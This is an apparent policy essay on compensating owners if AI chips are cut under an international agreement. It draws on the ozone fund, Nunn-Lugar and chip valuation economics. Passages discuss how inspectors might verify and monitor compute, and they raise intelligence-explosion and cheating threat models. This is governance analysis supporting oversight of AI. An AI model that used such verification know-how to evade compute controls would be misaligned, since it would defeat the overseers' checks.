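The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries had used relatively little of these chemicals and did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, and China and India then joined the protocol. Richer countries finance the fund, and an executive committee with equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries decides how to spend the money.

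The fund pays the incremental cost of compliance, meaning the cost beyond what a company would have spent anyway. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1.2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs. If $300,000 of that buys additional capacity and the new process saves $100,000, the incremental cost is $800,000. The fund reduces its grants in proportion to any ownership by companies from developed countries. It does not cover CFC-based capacity added after July 1995.

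Some grants have paid to close chemical factories. In 1999, the fund agreed to give China $150 million and India $82 million to end CFC production in stages. It paid in annual installments that depended on checks of each year's output. China finished in 2007, ahead of schedule. But in 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising again, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery and a government crackdown.

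An illegal CFC plant leaks gas that instruments can detect from far away, but a hidden data center releases nothing so distinctive. The few factories that make advanced chips are easier to watch, so the fund's method of paying for closure in installments and checking output each year would suit the factories better than the chips.

### How well the comparisons fit AI chips

| | Nunn-Lugar | Uranium purchase | Multilateral Fund | Cut in AI chips |
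|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | State | State | Mostly companies | Mostly companies |
| Commercial value | Very little | High after dilution | Moderate, with substitutes available | High, with no close substitute |
| Recipient | Poor after the Soviet collapse | Poor at first | Developing countries | China and some smaller states |
| Payer's own reductions | Under a separate treaty | Smaller and voluntary | Earlier than the recipients' | Would probably have to be the largest |
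| Rebuilding | Slow and expensive | Slow | Fairly easy | Fast while chip factories run |
| Money involved | About $10.6 billion by 2015 | $8 billion to $17 billion | More than $4 billion since 1991 | Possibly hundreds of billions |

Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas large companies do most AI development (Scher 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*). The Pentagon could reach an agreement with one defense ministry about thousands of missiles, but a payment to the Chinese government for chips would not settle how much of the money went to a company such as Alibaba or to its lenders. The Multilateral Fund is a closer precedent in this respect because it paid for changes at individual companies.

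The fund is also the closest precedent in commercial value, but CFC makers could switch to other chemicals, and their customers still got refrigerators. A company whose chips are destroyed cannot replace them with an equally good product that lacks the danger. Its claim would cover what the chips would still have earned, which could far exceed the cost of converting a factory.

Russia badly needed foreign money in the early 1990s, but China does not today, and it might see an offer of aid as an insult or a way to get foreign inspectors into its data centers. Russia came to take a similar view of Nunn-Lugar once its finances improved. In a bargain between Washington and Beijing, who paid whom would depend on which government wanted the cut more.

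The payer's conduct also affects whether the offer seems fair. The START treaty required both the United States and the Soviet Union to make reductions, and the United States diluted about 119 tonnes of its own weapons uranium. Russia still came to resent the one-sided access. The United States has far more AI chips than any other country, so it could hardly ask other countries to sell theirs while keeping its own.

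AI chips would be much easier to replace than missiles and submarines. If the world had 10 million AI chips and countries destroyed 5 million of them, factories making 2.5 million a year would restore the stock in two years, ignoring chips that wear out. Nunn-Lugar could pay once for each missile because Russia was not replacing its arsenal nearly that fast.

Scher compares the CFC market around the time of the Montreal Protocol, which he puts at roughly $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. Nvidia's value is 400 times larger, but it reflects many years of expected profits, while a market's size usually means one year of sales. The $725 billion that four US technology companies were on course to invest in 2026 is a better comparison. It is about 70 times the CFC market, or about 25 times after adjusting for inflation. Scher roughly guesses that the AI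 industry is one and a half orders of magnitude (about 30 times) larger than the CFC market was.

The sums for weapons look just as small. At their 2026 pace, the four technology companies invest as much as Nunn-Lugar's $10.6 billion in less than a week. The $2.4 billion spent on eliminating missiles, bombers and submarines would buy about 150,000 used chips at $16,000 each, only 1.5 times the hypothetical operator's stock of 100,000. No past program shows that one government would pay another country's companies the market value of a large part of their AI chips.

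### Where payments between countries could help most

Dismantling AI chips would cost much less than compensating their owners. If disconnecting, guarding and shredding a chip cost $500, doing so for a million chips would cost $500 million, slightly more than Nunn-Lugar's budget in 2000. Compensating the owners at $16,000 per chip would cost $16 billion. A government that refused to compensate a rival's companies might still pay for the shredders, transport and crews.

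Such aid would also help with inspection. A country that supplies the equipment has good reason to watch it being used and can film each chip's serial number before destruction. The National Academies found that visitor lists agreed in advance by both governments made visits to Russian sites easier, and recommended more remote monitoring. But aid helps inspectors only at the sites the recipient opens. The United States helped Russia build a storage facility for warhead plutonium and still could not be sure that the plutonium there came from dismantled weapons.

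Smaller countries are also the best candidates for compensation. In 1997, the United States bought 21 MiG-29 fighter jets from Moldova because it feared Moldova might sell them to a country that wanted aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons. A chip fund could similarly buy hardware from a country that had few chips but might resell them to a secret project. At $16,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $160 million. That is affordable even by the standards of today's Cooperative Threat Reduction program, which received $282.8 million for 2026 according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*.

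Foreign companies may own much of the hardware in smaller countries. If an American hyperscaler owns a data center in Malaysia, it would get little or nothing under the Multilateral Fund's ownership rule, but Malaysia could still claim for lost jobs and an oversized power connection. A fund with limited money could pay local owners and host countries first and leave the hyperscaler's claim to the US government.

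Payment does not have to be in cash. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the international agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons help their members with peaceful uses of the technology, and suggests that members of an AI agreement could share safe applications in the same way. A country with few chips might value guaranteed access to medical or educational AI more than a one-time payment for its hardware. The supplier could also withdraw access if the country broke the agreement, but could not take back money the country had already spent.

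## The case for keeping the chips in supervised use or letting them wear out

A government that buys a chip and shreds it wastes whatever the chip could still have earned. If the owner may keep the chip for safe work, the loss is smaller, so there is less to compensate. The uranium purchase saved money in this way because power companies paid for the diluted fuel. Governments could also leave existing chips in use but stop owners from replacing them, so that most chips earn back their cost before they wear out.

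### What owners would keep under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would leave the chips privately owned. Within 120 days, each country would have to list every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s and house it at a site that inspectors can visit. A large data center could stay where it is. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data center and use it remotely, which Scher and colleagues do not consider very burdensome.

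The draft's main limits apply to training. It bans runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Companies could still run existing models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the draft allows exceptions for work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

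Inspectors could enforce part of this by requiring slow cables between the chips. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run.

The draft contains little about money. In the introduction, Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. According to a comment on the article about moving chips, the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, if it paid appropriate compensation. But the articles on existing chips, chip production and chip use set no price. They also do not specify who would pay to move the small clusters, or to build the extra data center space that Scher and colleagues think the move might require.

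### What supervision would cost an owner

Chips lose value when their most profitable use becomes illegal. Suppose the hypothetical operator's 100,000 chips would each earn $8,000 a year for two more years, or $1.6 billion in all, ignoring interest. The table compares four rules, assuming rents for each kind of work stay the same.

| Rule | Operator still earns | Operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy half the chips | $800 million | $800 million |
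| Keep all the chips; permitted work pays $6,000 a year | $1.2 billion | $400 million |
| Keep all the chips; permitted work pays $4,000 a year | $800 million | $800 million |
| Switch all the chips off for a year, then allow work that pays $6,000 | $600 million | $1 billion |

Supervision costs this operator less than destroying half its chips only if the supervised chips keep more than half their earnings. In practice, rents would change in ways that reduce supervision's advantage. Destroying half of all chips would make the rest scarcer and raise their rents, while a ban on large training runs would shift the chips used for those runs into the permitted market and lower rents there.

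A shutdown like the one in the last row could happen under the MIRI draft, which requires owners to switch chips off whenever inspectors cannot confirm what the chips are doing. On-site inspection could allow many chips to keep running at first. Scher and colleagues expect reliable remote monitoring to need another two to five years of development, and they are optimistic that engineers could then add it to existing chips in one to two years. On that schedule, it would arrive too late for the operator's chips, which have only two years of earnings left.

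Checking how someone uses a finished model is also harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this was manageable because existing models seemed unable to do much to advance AI research. They warned that checking would become harder, or even impossible, as models improved. According to Astral Codex Ten, coding agents, which are AI systems that write software with little help, quickly came into wide use in early 2026. An agreement signed now might therefore have to forbid some work that the draft would have permitted, which would increase the owners' losses.

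Those losses would vary greatly between companies. A neocloud that rents out chips to run finished models might lose little. A developer that built a cluster to train its next model would lose the main use of its chips, and the fast network linking them would be of little use. This uneven split is fairer than destroying the same share of everyone's chips, because the argument that owners chose the risk is strongest against developers of advanced models. If a developer rents its chips, though, some of the loss could pass to the cloud company that owns them.

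A government that still wanted to compensate owners could pay the difference between a chip's value before the rule and its value in permitted work. If a chip earned $6,000 a year in that work, the difference would be about $4,000, a quarter of the cost of buying the chip outright. But the government would owe something on nearly every chip, not just on those it removed, and it would have to estimate what each owner could earn from permitted work. Owners would have a reason to understate those earnings.

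### Plan A's shared data centers

Plan A restricts AI companies less than the MIRI draft does. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announced the plan in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

The United States and China would tell chipmakers to supply only licensed customers and move nearly all existing chips to licensed data centers that both countries could audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would continue to train models and use them for business. The two governments would set a limit on how capable the models could be and raise it together.

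The chip industry would grow under this plan. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, calculates in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the world's computing capacity would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Chipmakers would gain customers, and most chip owners would keep their hardware but have less freedom in how they use it.

Landlords and power utilities could fare much worse. Plan A puts nearly all American data centers in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's as punishment for cheating. If American companies moved their chips to Mongolia, they would leave behind halls, substations and power lines. The owners of those facilities would lose money if nobody else wanted them, even though every chip survived.

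Astral Codex Ten's explanation of how the chips would reach the shared sites does not discuss compensation for any of these owners. The large payments it describes go to the public, through a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 per person in 2033. It argues that powerful AI would create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone, with the economy growing by more than 10% a year and eventually more than 100%. Growth that fast would probably make up for the owners' losses. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that mainstream economists expect about 3% a year. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, even the AI commentator Zvi, who wants governments to consider the plan seriously, finds its economic projections too optimistic.

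Owners would also have trouble predicting which work would remain legal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticizing the plan, objects that the plan gives the two governments no procedure for deciding what to permit. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works, and the American and Chinese presidents shout at and threaten each other over the phone before agreeing to ban it. A company that had bought chips for that work would lose much of its investment. One of the plan's authors replied that the group would gladly adopt a better procedure and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. Governments could reassure owners by guaranteeing certain uses for the life of a chip, but if one of those uses turned out to be dangerous, they would have to compensate owners or break the guarantee.

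### How quickly chips would wear out

If governments stopped the supply of new chips, how quickly the number of working chips fell would depend on how long the existing ones lasted. Scher and colleagues put the typical life cycle of an AI chip at only a few years. The table starts with 100 chips spread evenly across all ages, and assumes that each chip works for exactly its service life and that nobody replaces it.

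| Years after the supply stops | Three-year life | Five-year life | Seven-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 67 | 80 | 86 |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | 71 |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 57 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 43 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attrition would remove half the chips in a year and a half if they last three years, and in three and a half years if they last seven. The decline would probably start more slowly than that, because most chips in a fast-growing industry are new. If purchases had doubled every year and chips lasted five years, 77 of the 100 would still be working after three years, compared with 40 if purchases had been steady.

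A ban on new chips would also lead owners to run their old ones until they broke, whatever lifetime their accounts assumed. Owners often retire a working chip because a newer one would earn more from the same space and power, and the ban would remove that reason. The seven-year column may therefore be a better guide than the three-year one.

Better algorithms would offset much of the decline. If the computation needed to train a given model kept falling by two-thirds each year, the 60 chips left after two years in the five-year column could do as much work as 540 chips could at the start. Even if that progress slowed, letting chips wear out would be too slow for a government that believes it has only months to act.

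Letting chips wear out without replacing them would leave most of the cost with chipmakers. If the world had 10 million AI chips that lasted five years, owners would normally replace about 2 million a year. At $30,000 per chip, the lost sales would total $60 billion a year, while the owners of the remaining chips could charge higher rents. A government could tax part of that gain to compensate chipmakers, much as West Coast fishermen paid for the boats that left their fishery.

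The MIRI draft does not go this far, since its optional limits on production would let owners replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved work. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if inspectors could not track production, but note that the world would lose the value of the work those chips could have done.

Davidson leans toward stopping hardware growth early and letting AI improve slowly through software. One of his reasons is that governments can easily allow more chips later if the limit proves too strict, but will find it hard to remove data centers and factories that have become hugely valuable. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests exploring a version of Plan A that relies mainly on limiting computing capacity. Such a limit would be cheapest before companies had ordered the chips and built data centers for them.

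### Turning stranded data centers into a public cloud

A government that bought out the owners could use the data centers instead of scrapping them. In *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper, Ramzanali (2026) wants the US Congress to turn data centers stranded by a financial crash into a public cloud and to keep funding AI research for public purposes. More than 3,000 data centers were under construction or planned in the United States when the paper appeared. Ramzanali opposes a bailout of AI companies and would attach conditions to any relief, such as a public stake in the companies that receive it.

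The paper is about a crash that begins when investors stop expecting a good return. In such a crash, the government could buy data centers cheaply from bankrupt owners. The price would be harder to settle after a mandatory cut, because the government's own order would have lowered it. Paying the lower price would leave owners with most of the loss, while paying the price from before the order would be a buyout like the ones already described.

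A buyout would cost taxpayers less if the government kept using the chips. Suppose it paid $16,000 for a chip and earned $4,000 a year from permitted work for two years, after running costs. Taxpayers would recover $8,000, half the price, whereas shredding the chip would recover almost nothing. The landlord could also keep its tenant, and the utility could keep its customer. But a government-run cloud would do little to reassure a rival country, because the US government would still have the chips.

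### What happens if the agreement collapses

Scher and colleagues concede that a country that kept its chips might be able to break the agreement and build superintelligence before others could stop it. If the chips and the factories that make them were gone, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They still prefer supervision because they think strong inspections and governments willing to enforce the rules would be enough, and they doubt that the extra time is worth losing every AI chip.

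Davidson thinks Plan A would increase the danger by letting the stock of chips grow. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing capacity would make this process about five times faster. With a hundred times as much, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks.

The threat to destroy a cheater's data centers is meant to prevent this, but Forethought's critique questions whether either government would carry it out. A country that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own, and its companies would lobby hard against the attack. Davidson cites Nvidia's success in getting export controls lifted as a smaller, early example of such pressure.

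Destroying the chips at the outset might not produce a more durable agreement. According to Zvi, Plan A rejects a complete shutdown as likely to be unstable and hard to win support for. Countries that still benefit from AI have more to lose if an agreement fails. Even so, Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A puts the chance of its own deal collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%.

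The threat also means that supervision may only postpone the owners' loss and make it larger. Suppose today's chips are worth 100, and destroying half of them would cost 50. If the supervised stock grew until it was worth 1,000, a 5% chance of losing all of it would have the same expected cost. Companies that bought chips after the agreement would have knowingly accepted this risk, so they would have a weaker claim to compensation than today's owners. Governments could make that clear before construction by stating in each data center's license that they would not compensate the owner if they had to destroy the center.

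## How much there would be to compensate

The cost of compensating for a cut in AI chips depends on how many chips there are and what each is still worth, regardless of who pays. Researchers can estimate the number fairly well, but the value is harder to estimate because it depends on how long the chips will keep earning money.

### Spending and the share that goes to chips

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to October guidance added up in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. In June, *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy 2026), gave a figure of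 about $670 billion for the largest US technology companies, which is already out of date.

The companies report broader categories than chips. Alphabet, Google's parent, put about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter into servers and networking equipment and the rest into data centers. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending goes to short-lived assets, according to Axios' *Meta and Microsoft report ballooning AI expenses* (2026). Applying 65% to all four companies would give about $475 billion for 2026. That overstates spending on AI chips because it includes ordinary servers and cables, and because about a third of Amazon's spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud business.

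Capital spending also leaves out what the companies have promised to buy later. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. These cover energy and other supplies as well as computing equipment. If a cut also stopped owners from replacing chips, they would no longer want some of these orders.

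### The number of chips and who owns them

Researchers add up different models of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their computing speed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026.

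*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large sites had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a similar world total of about 44 million, though some of the sites counted were still under construction.

About 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds around a quarter of the world's capacity, mostly in chips of its own design. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the capacity they use.

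The cost of this stock is less certain. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing between February 2022 and October 2025 was $263.5 billion, the sum of Epoch AI's yearly figures. Spread over all 20 million H100-equivalents, that is about $13,000 each. The true average must be higher, because that revenue excludes other chipmakers and Nvidia's sales in the last two months of 2025. But newer chips may have cost less for the same capacity, so $15,000 is a reasonable round figure for the whole stock. At that price, the world's AI chips would have cost about $750 billion by the end of 2026.

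### Debt secured on chips and data centers

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centers out of current income, but their spending has caught up with that income. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of the five largest would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash that quarter than they took in. They can cover the difference from savings or by borrowing. An ordinary hyperscaler bond is a claim on the whole company, so a very large business would still back the bond if the company lost half its chips.

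Lenders to separate project companies have less protection. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings once they open. Other investors must provide the remaining $33 billion or so. Meta's rent repays them, so their risk from a mandatory cut depends on whether the lease would then let Meta leave.

Total lending secured on the chips can only be estimated roughly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits a cluster to the technology company that controls it, even when outside investors own part of it or a lender holds it as collateral, and warns against using the figures for financial analysis. Owners other than the five hyperscalers hold 29% of capacity, which would have cost about $220 billion at $15,000 per H100-equivalent. If they had all borrowed two-thirds of that, as the hypothetical operator did,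 they would owe about $145 billion. Many probably borrowed less, and some borrowed nothing.

### How long a chip keeps its value

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected working life. A $30,000 chip loses $5,000 of book value a year over a six-year life, or $10,000 a year over a three-year life. Assuming a longer life raises reported profits in the early years, so investors argue about which estimate is right.

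Alphabet depreciates most servers and networking equipment over six years. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that such long lives overstate profits when Nvidia brings out better chips every two or three years. About $33 billion of Alphabet's spending in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment. Depreciating that equipment over six years would reduce yearly profits by $5.6 billion, and over three years by $11 billion.

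In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI calls the lifespan of AI hardware controversial but thinks many chips from 2023 or earlier are still in service. But a chip that still runs may be worth little once better ones are on sale.

Rents and resale prices are better evidence of value than company accounts, because they show what someone will pay for an old chip today. Strong demand currently supports both, since customers who are short of capacity will rent old chips as well as new ones. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for running AI models seems to be growing much faster than the supply of chips. Microsoft's chief financial officer said in October that the company still had more demand than it could meet. Anthropic's spending on computing and other infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh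 You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

There is also evidence for faster aging. Epoch AI found that in the year before November 2026, the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. New chips have therefore improved more at running agents than in raw speed. If agents keep taking over the market, an H100 will lose value faster than a comparison of computing speeds implies. Today's shortage could also end, so a government that set its prices during the shortage would pay owners for rents that might not have lasted.

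Book value is a poor guide to compensation because it depends on which accounts are used. Companies can deduct a chip's full cost from their taxes at once, so a chip valued at $20,000 in the accounts shareholders see may already be valued at zero in the tax accounts. An owner seeking compensation would prefer the higher figure.

### The value of 50,000 surrendered chips

The hypothetical operator's 50,000 surrendered chips cost $1.5 billion. After two years, their book value is $1 billion if the operator depreciates them over six years, $750 million if over four years and $500 million if over three.

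Another method is to add up the rent the chips would still have earned. At the earlier figure of $8,000 per chip a year, two more years of rent comes to $800 million, ignoring interest. Four more years, with rent falling by 30% each year, would bring slightly over $1 billion. If customers use a chip 70% of the time, a ten-cent change in the hourly rent changes the two-year total by about $61 million.

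Replacement cost is what the operator would pay today for chips that do the same work. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, or an average of about 2.5 per chip, according to Epoch AI. If the operator could buy chips like these for a hypothetical $35,000 each, it would need 20,000 of them to match 50,000 H100s and would pay $700 million.

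Replacing a whole site costs far more. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that rate, replacing 50,000 H100-equivalents would cost $2.5 billion. But this includes buildings and power connections, which the operator would keep, and it assumes that new equipment replaces two-year-old equipment.

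The table shows what each valuation means for the lender, to whom the operator owes $2 billion. It assumes that the lender can rely only on the chips and the compensation, and that each of the 50,000 remaining chips is worth as much as a surrendered one.

| Valuation | Per chip | 50,000 chips | Lender's shortfall without compensation | Lender's shortfall if it receives all the compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
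| Original cost | $30,000 | $1.5 billion | $500 million | None |
| Book value, six-year life | $20,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion | None |
| Two years of rent | $16,000 | $800 million | $1.2 billion | $400 million |
| Book value, four-year life | $15,000 | $750 million | $1.25 billion | $500 million |
| Replacement cost | $14,000 | $700 million | $1.3 billion | $600 million |
| Book value, three-year life | $10,000 | $500 million | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |

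The shortfalls in the last column would exist without the government's order. If the chips are worth $10,000 each, all 100,000 were worth $1 billion before the order, and the lender was already $1 billion short. Compensation at market value leaves the lender in the same position.

Compensation at original cost would rescue the operator. It would receive $1.5 billion for chips worth $500 million and could cut its debt to $500 million, which the value of its remaining chips would just cover. That would be the kind of bailout the AI Now Institute opposes.

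### Why an industry-wide cut is different

Rents would hardly change if only one operator gave up chips, but they would rise if every owner did. How much they rise depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. If rent rises 1%, customers rent about 2% fewer chips with an elasticity of 2 and about 0.5% fewer with an elasticity of 0.5.

If the elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price, halving the supply multiplies the rent by 2 to the power of 1/*e*. With an elasticity of 0.5, the rent quadruples, so half as many chips bring in twice the total revenue. With an elasticity of 2, the rent rises by 41% and total revenue falls by 29%.

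Suppose the operator's chips each rent for $10,000 a year and cost $2,000 a year to run, which leaves the $8,000 used above.

| Situation | Yearly rent per chip | Total rental revenue in the market | Operator's yearly earnings after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $10,000 | No change | $800 million |
| Only this operator gives up half | $10,000 | Almost no change | $400 million |
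| Everyone gives up half, elasticity 2 | $14,100 | Down 29% | $607 million |
| Everyone gives up half, elasticity 1 | $20,000 | No change | $900 million |
| Everyone gives up half, elasticity 0.5 | $40,000 | Doubles | $1.9 billion |

If the elasticity is 1 or less, the operator earns more after the cut than before it. Owners do not destroy chips voluntarily to get this result, because each would do better to keep its own while the others destroyed theirs. A government order would restrict supply across all owners, as a cartel does, and full compensation on top of the higher earnings would be a windfall.

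These figures depend on several assumptions. Nobody has measured how customers would respond to so large a cut, and an elasticity that fits small price changes may not fit a fourfold one. Fast growth in spending shows that customers want more computing each year, but it doesn't show how much they would give up if rents doubled. The calculation also assumes that no new chips arrive and that owners can raise rents. An operator that has promised its chips to a customer at a fixed price for several years cannot raise the rent, so much of the gain would go to the customer.

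If customers could rent chips abroad, a cut in only one country would raise rents less than the same cut in every country. Suppose the United States has 72% of the world's chips and destroys half of them, while other countries destroy none. World supply would fall by 36%. With an elasticity of 2, rents would rise by 25% and American owners' revenue would fall by 37.5%, compared with 29% if every country destroyed half its chips. With an elasticity of 1, American owners would lose 22% of their revenue and foreign owners would gain 56%. American owners would therefore have a better case for compensation if their country acted alone.

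Scarcity would also offset less of owners' losses if the agreement banned the most valuable work, such as training advanced models, because demand would fall along with supply. Suppose the ban led customers to want 30% fewer chips at any given rent. With half the chips gone and an elasticity of 1, rents would rise by 40% instead of doubling, and total revenue would fall by 30%. If customers wanted half as many chips, rents would not rise and owners would lose half their revenue.

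### Totals for a 50% cut in the United States

The estimates below assume that half of the AI chips in the United States, which has 72% of the world's total, are given up at the end of 2026. If capacity has been growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, companies bought 60% of it in the past 12 months. The accounting life therefore affects book value less for the country than for the hypothetical operator, whose chips are all two years old. The country's chips would have an average book value of 82% of their cost on a six-year life, 73% on a four-year life and 66% on a three-year life, assuming the cost per unit of capacity has stayed the same.

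| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock in H100-equivalents | 40 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Removed in the United States | 14.4 million | 18 million | 18 million |
| Average cost per H100-equivalent | $10,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Original cost of what owners give up | $144 billion | $270 billion | $360 billion |
| Working life | Three years | Four years | Six years |
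| Value after depreciation | $95 billion | $198 billion | $295 billion |
| Stranded buildings and power connections | Not included | Not included | $194 billion |
| Total | About $95 billion | About $200 billion | About $490 billion |

The low estimate starts from the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025, while the others start from the 20 million sold. It also uses a lower price, because companies such as Google design their own chips and so avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. The high estimate uses a price high enough to cover servers and network equipment that are useless without the chips. It also assumes that buildings and power connections cost $35 for every $65 of equipment, as they do at Alphabet, and that the half serving the destroyed chips becomes worthless. This last assumption is pessimistic, since a landlord might find another tenant.

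The middle total is slightly less than the four companies spent on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. If ownership of American chips is divided as it is worldwide, about $140 billion of the total would go to the five hyperscalers, including $50 billion to Google, and about $58 billion would go to neoclouds and other owners. A government that compensated only these smaller owners would cut its bill by more than two-thirds. Under the same assumptions, compensating owners for a 50% cut in China would cost less than $30 billion, though Chinese owners may have paid more for each unit of capacity because they rely on weaker chips.

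None of the totals includes disposal, canceled orders or the effect of scarcity. Scarcity could lower the bill, because higher rents on the remaining chips would offset some of the owners' loss, but it could also raise the bill substantially if the government valued the surrendered chips at those higher rents. With an elasticity of 1 and a cut in every country, rents would double and the middle total could rise to about $400 billion. Using prices from before the announcement would avoid this increase, if the courts allowed it.

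### Why share prices would fall by more

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, proposed going much further than a 50% cut in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A. China, the United States and its allies would destroy a large part of their AI chips, along with the factories that make them and the machines in those factories. The commenter conceded that compensating the companies would be expensive, but doubted that the financial loss would be more than twice the loss from the stock market crash that Plan A would cause by ending hopes of rapid growth.

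Another participant objected that delaying enormous growth by a hundred years should cost investors more than twice as much as delaying it by ten. The ratio depends on the discount rate. At 3% a year, a ten-year delay removes 26% of the present value of a future profit and a hundred-year delay removes 95%, which is 3.7 times as much. The ratio falls to two only at a rate of about 7%. The first commenter accepted the point but replied that Plan A also begins with a shutdown, and investors could not be sure it would end. He or she guessed that Plan A's initial crash would be 30% to 50% as large as the crash from dismantling the industry. The other participant thought even 30% might be too high.

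This exchange is about the fall in share prices and gives no estimate of the compensation, which could be enormously different. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on October 29, 2026, after disappointing results, and that the company lost $500 billion of market value. That loss was larger than the high estimate for half of all the AI chips in the United States.

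Share prices include expected growth, while a used chip's price reflects only what the chip can earn in its few remaining years. The stock market valued Nvidia at $4 trillion in August 2025. If a cut halved that value, shareholders would lose $2 trillion, ten times the middle estimate, and a program that paid for surrendered chips would cover very little of the loss.

Dismantling the whole industry would cost more than any total in the table. Destroying every AI chip in the United States would double the middle estimate to about $400 billion, and chip factory owners and their equipment suppliers would also have claims.

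## Whether the US Constitution would require payment

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property "for public use, without just compensation." If Congress ordered a cut in AI chips and provided no money, owners could still sue for payment. They would have a very good claim if they had to hand the chips over, but probably a poor one if they had to switch them off, even if they lost the same amount either way.

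No court has ruled on an order to give up AI chips, and lawyers writing about AI and the Takings Clause have mostly discussed other property. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) considers rules that make developers disclose trade secrets. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argues that the government would have to pay if it took stock in AI companies. Older cases about raisins, cedar trees, gold mines and gun parts are the best guide for chips.

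### Seizing property and regulating it

Courts once applied the Takings Clause only when the government took property directly. In 1922, the Supreme Court held that a regulation can also be a taking if it goes "too far." The government still nearly always has to pay when it seizes or occupies property, but when it only restricts what owners may do with their property, a court weighs the circumstances and the government is much more likely to win.

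The leading case on seizing movable property is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal committee could order raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, free of charge, to support prices. It demanded 47% of the crop in one season and 30% in the next. The Horne family turned the government's trucks away. Officials fined them about $484,000, the market value of the raisins they withheld, and added a penalty of just over $200,000.

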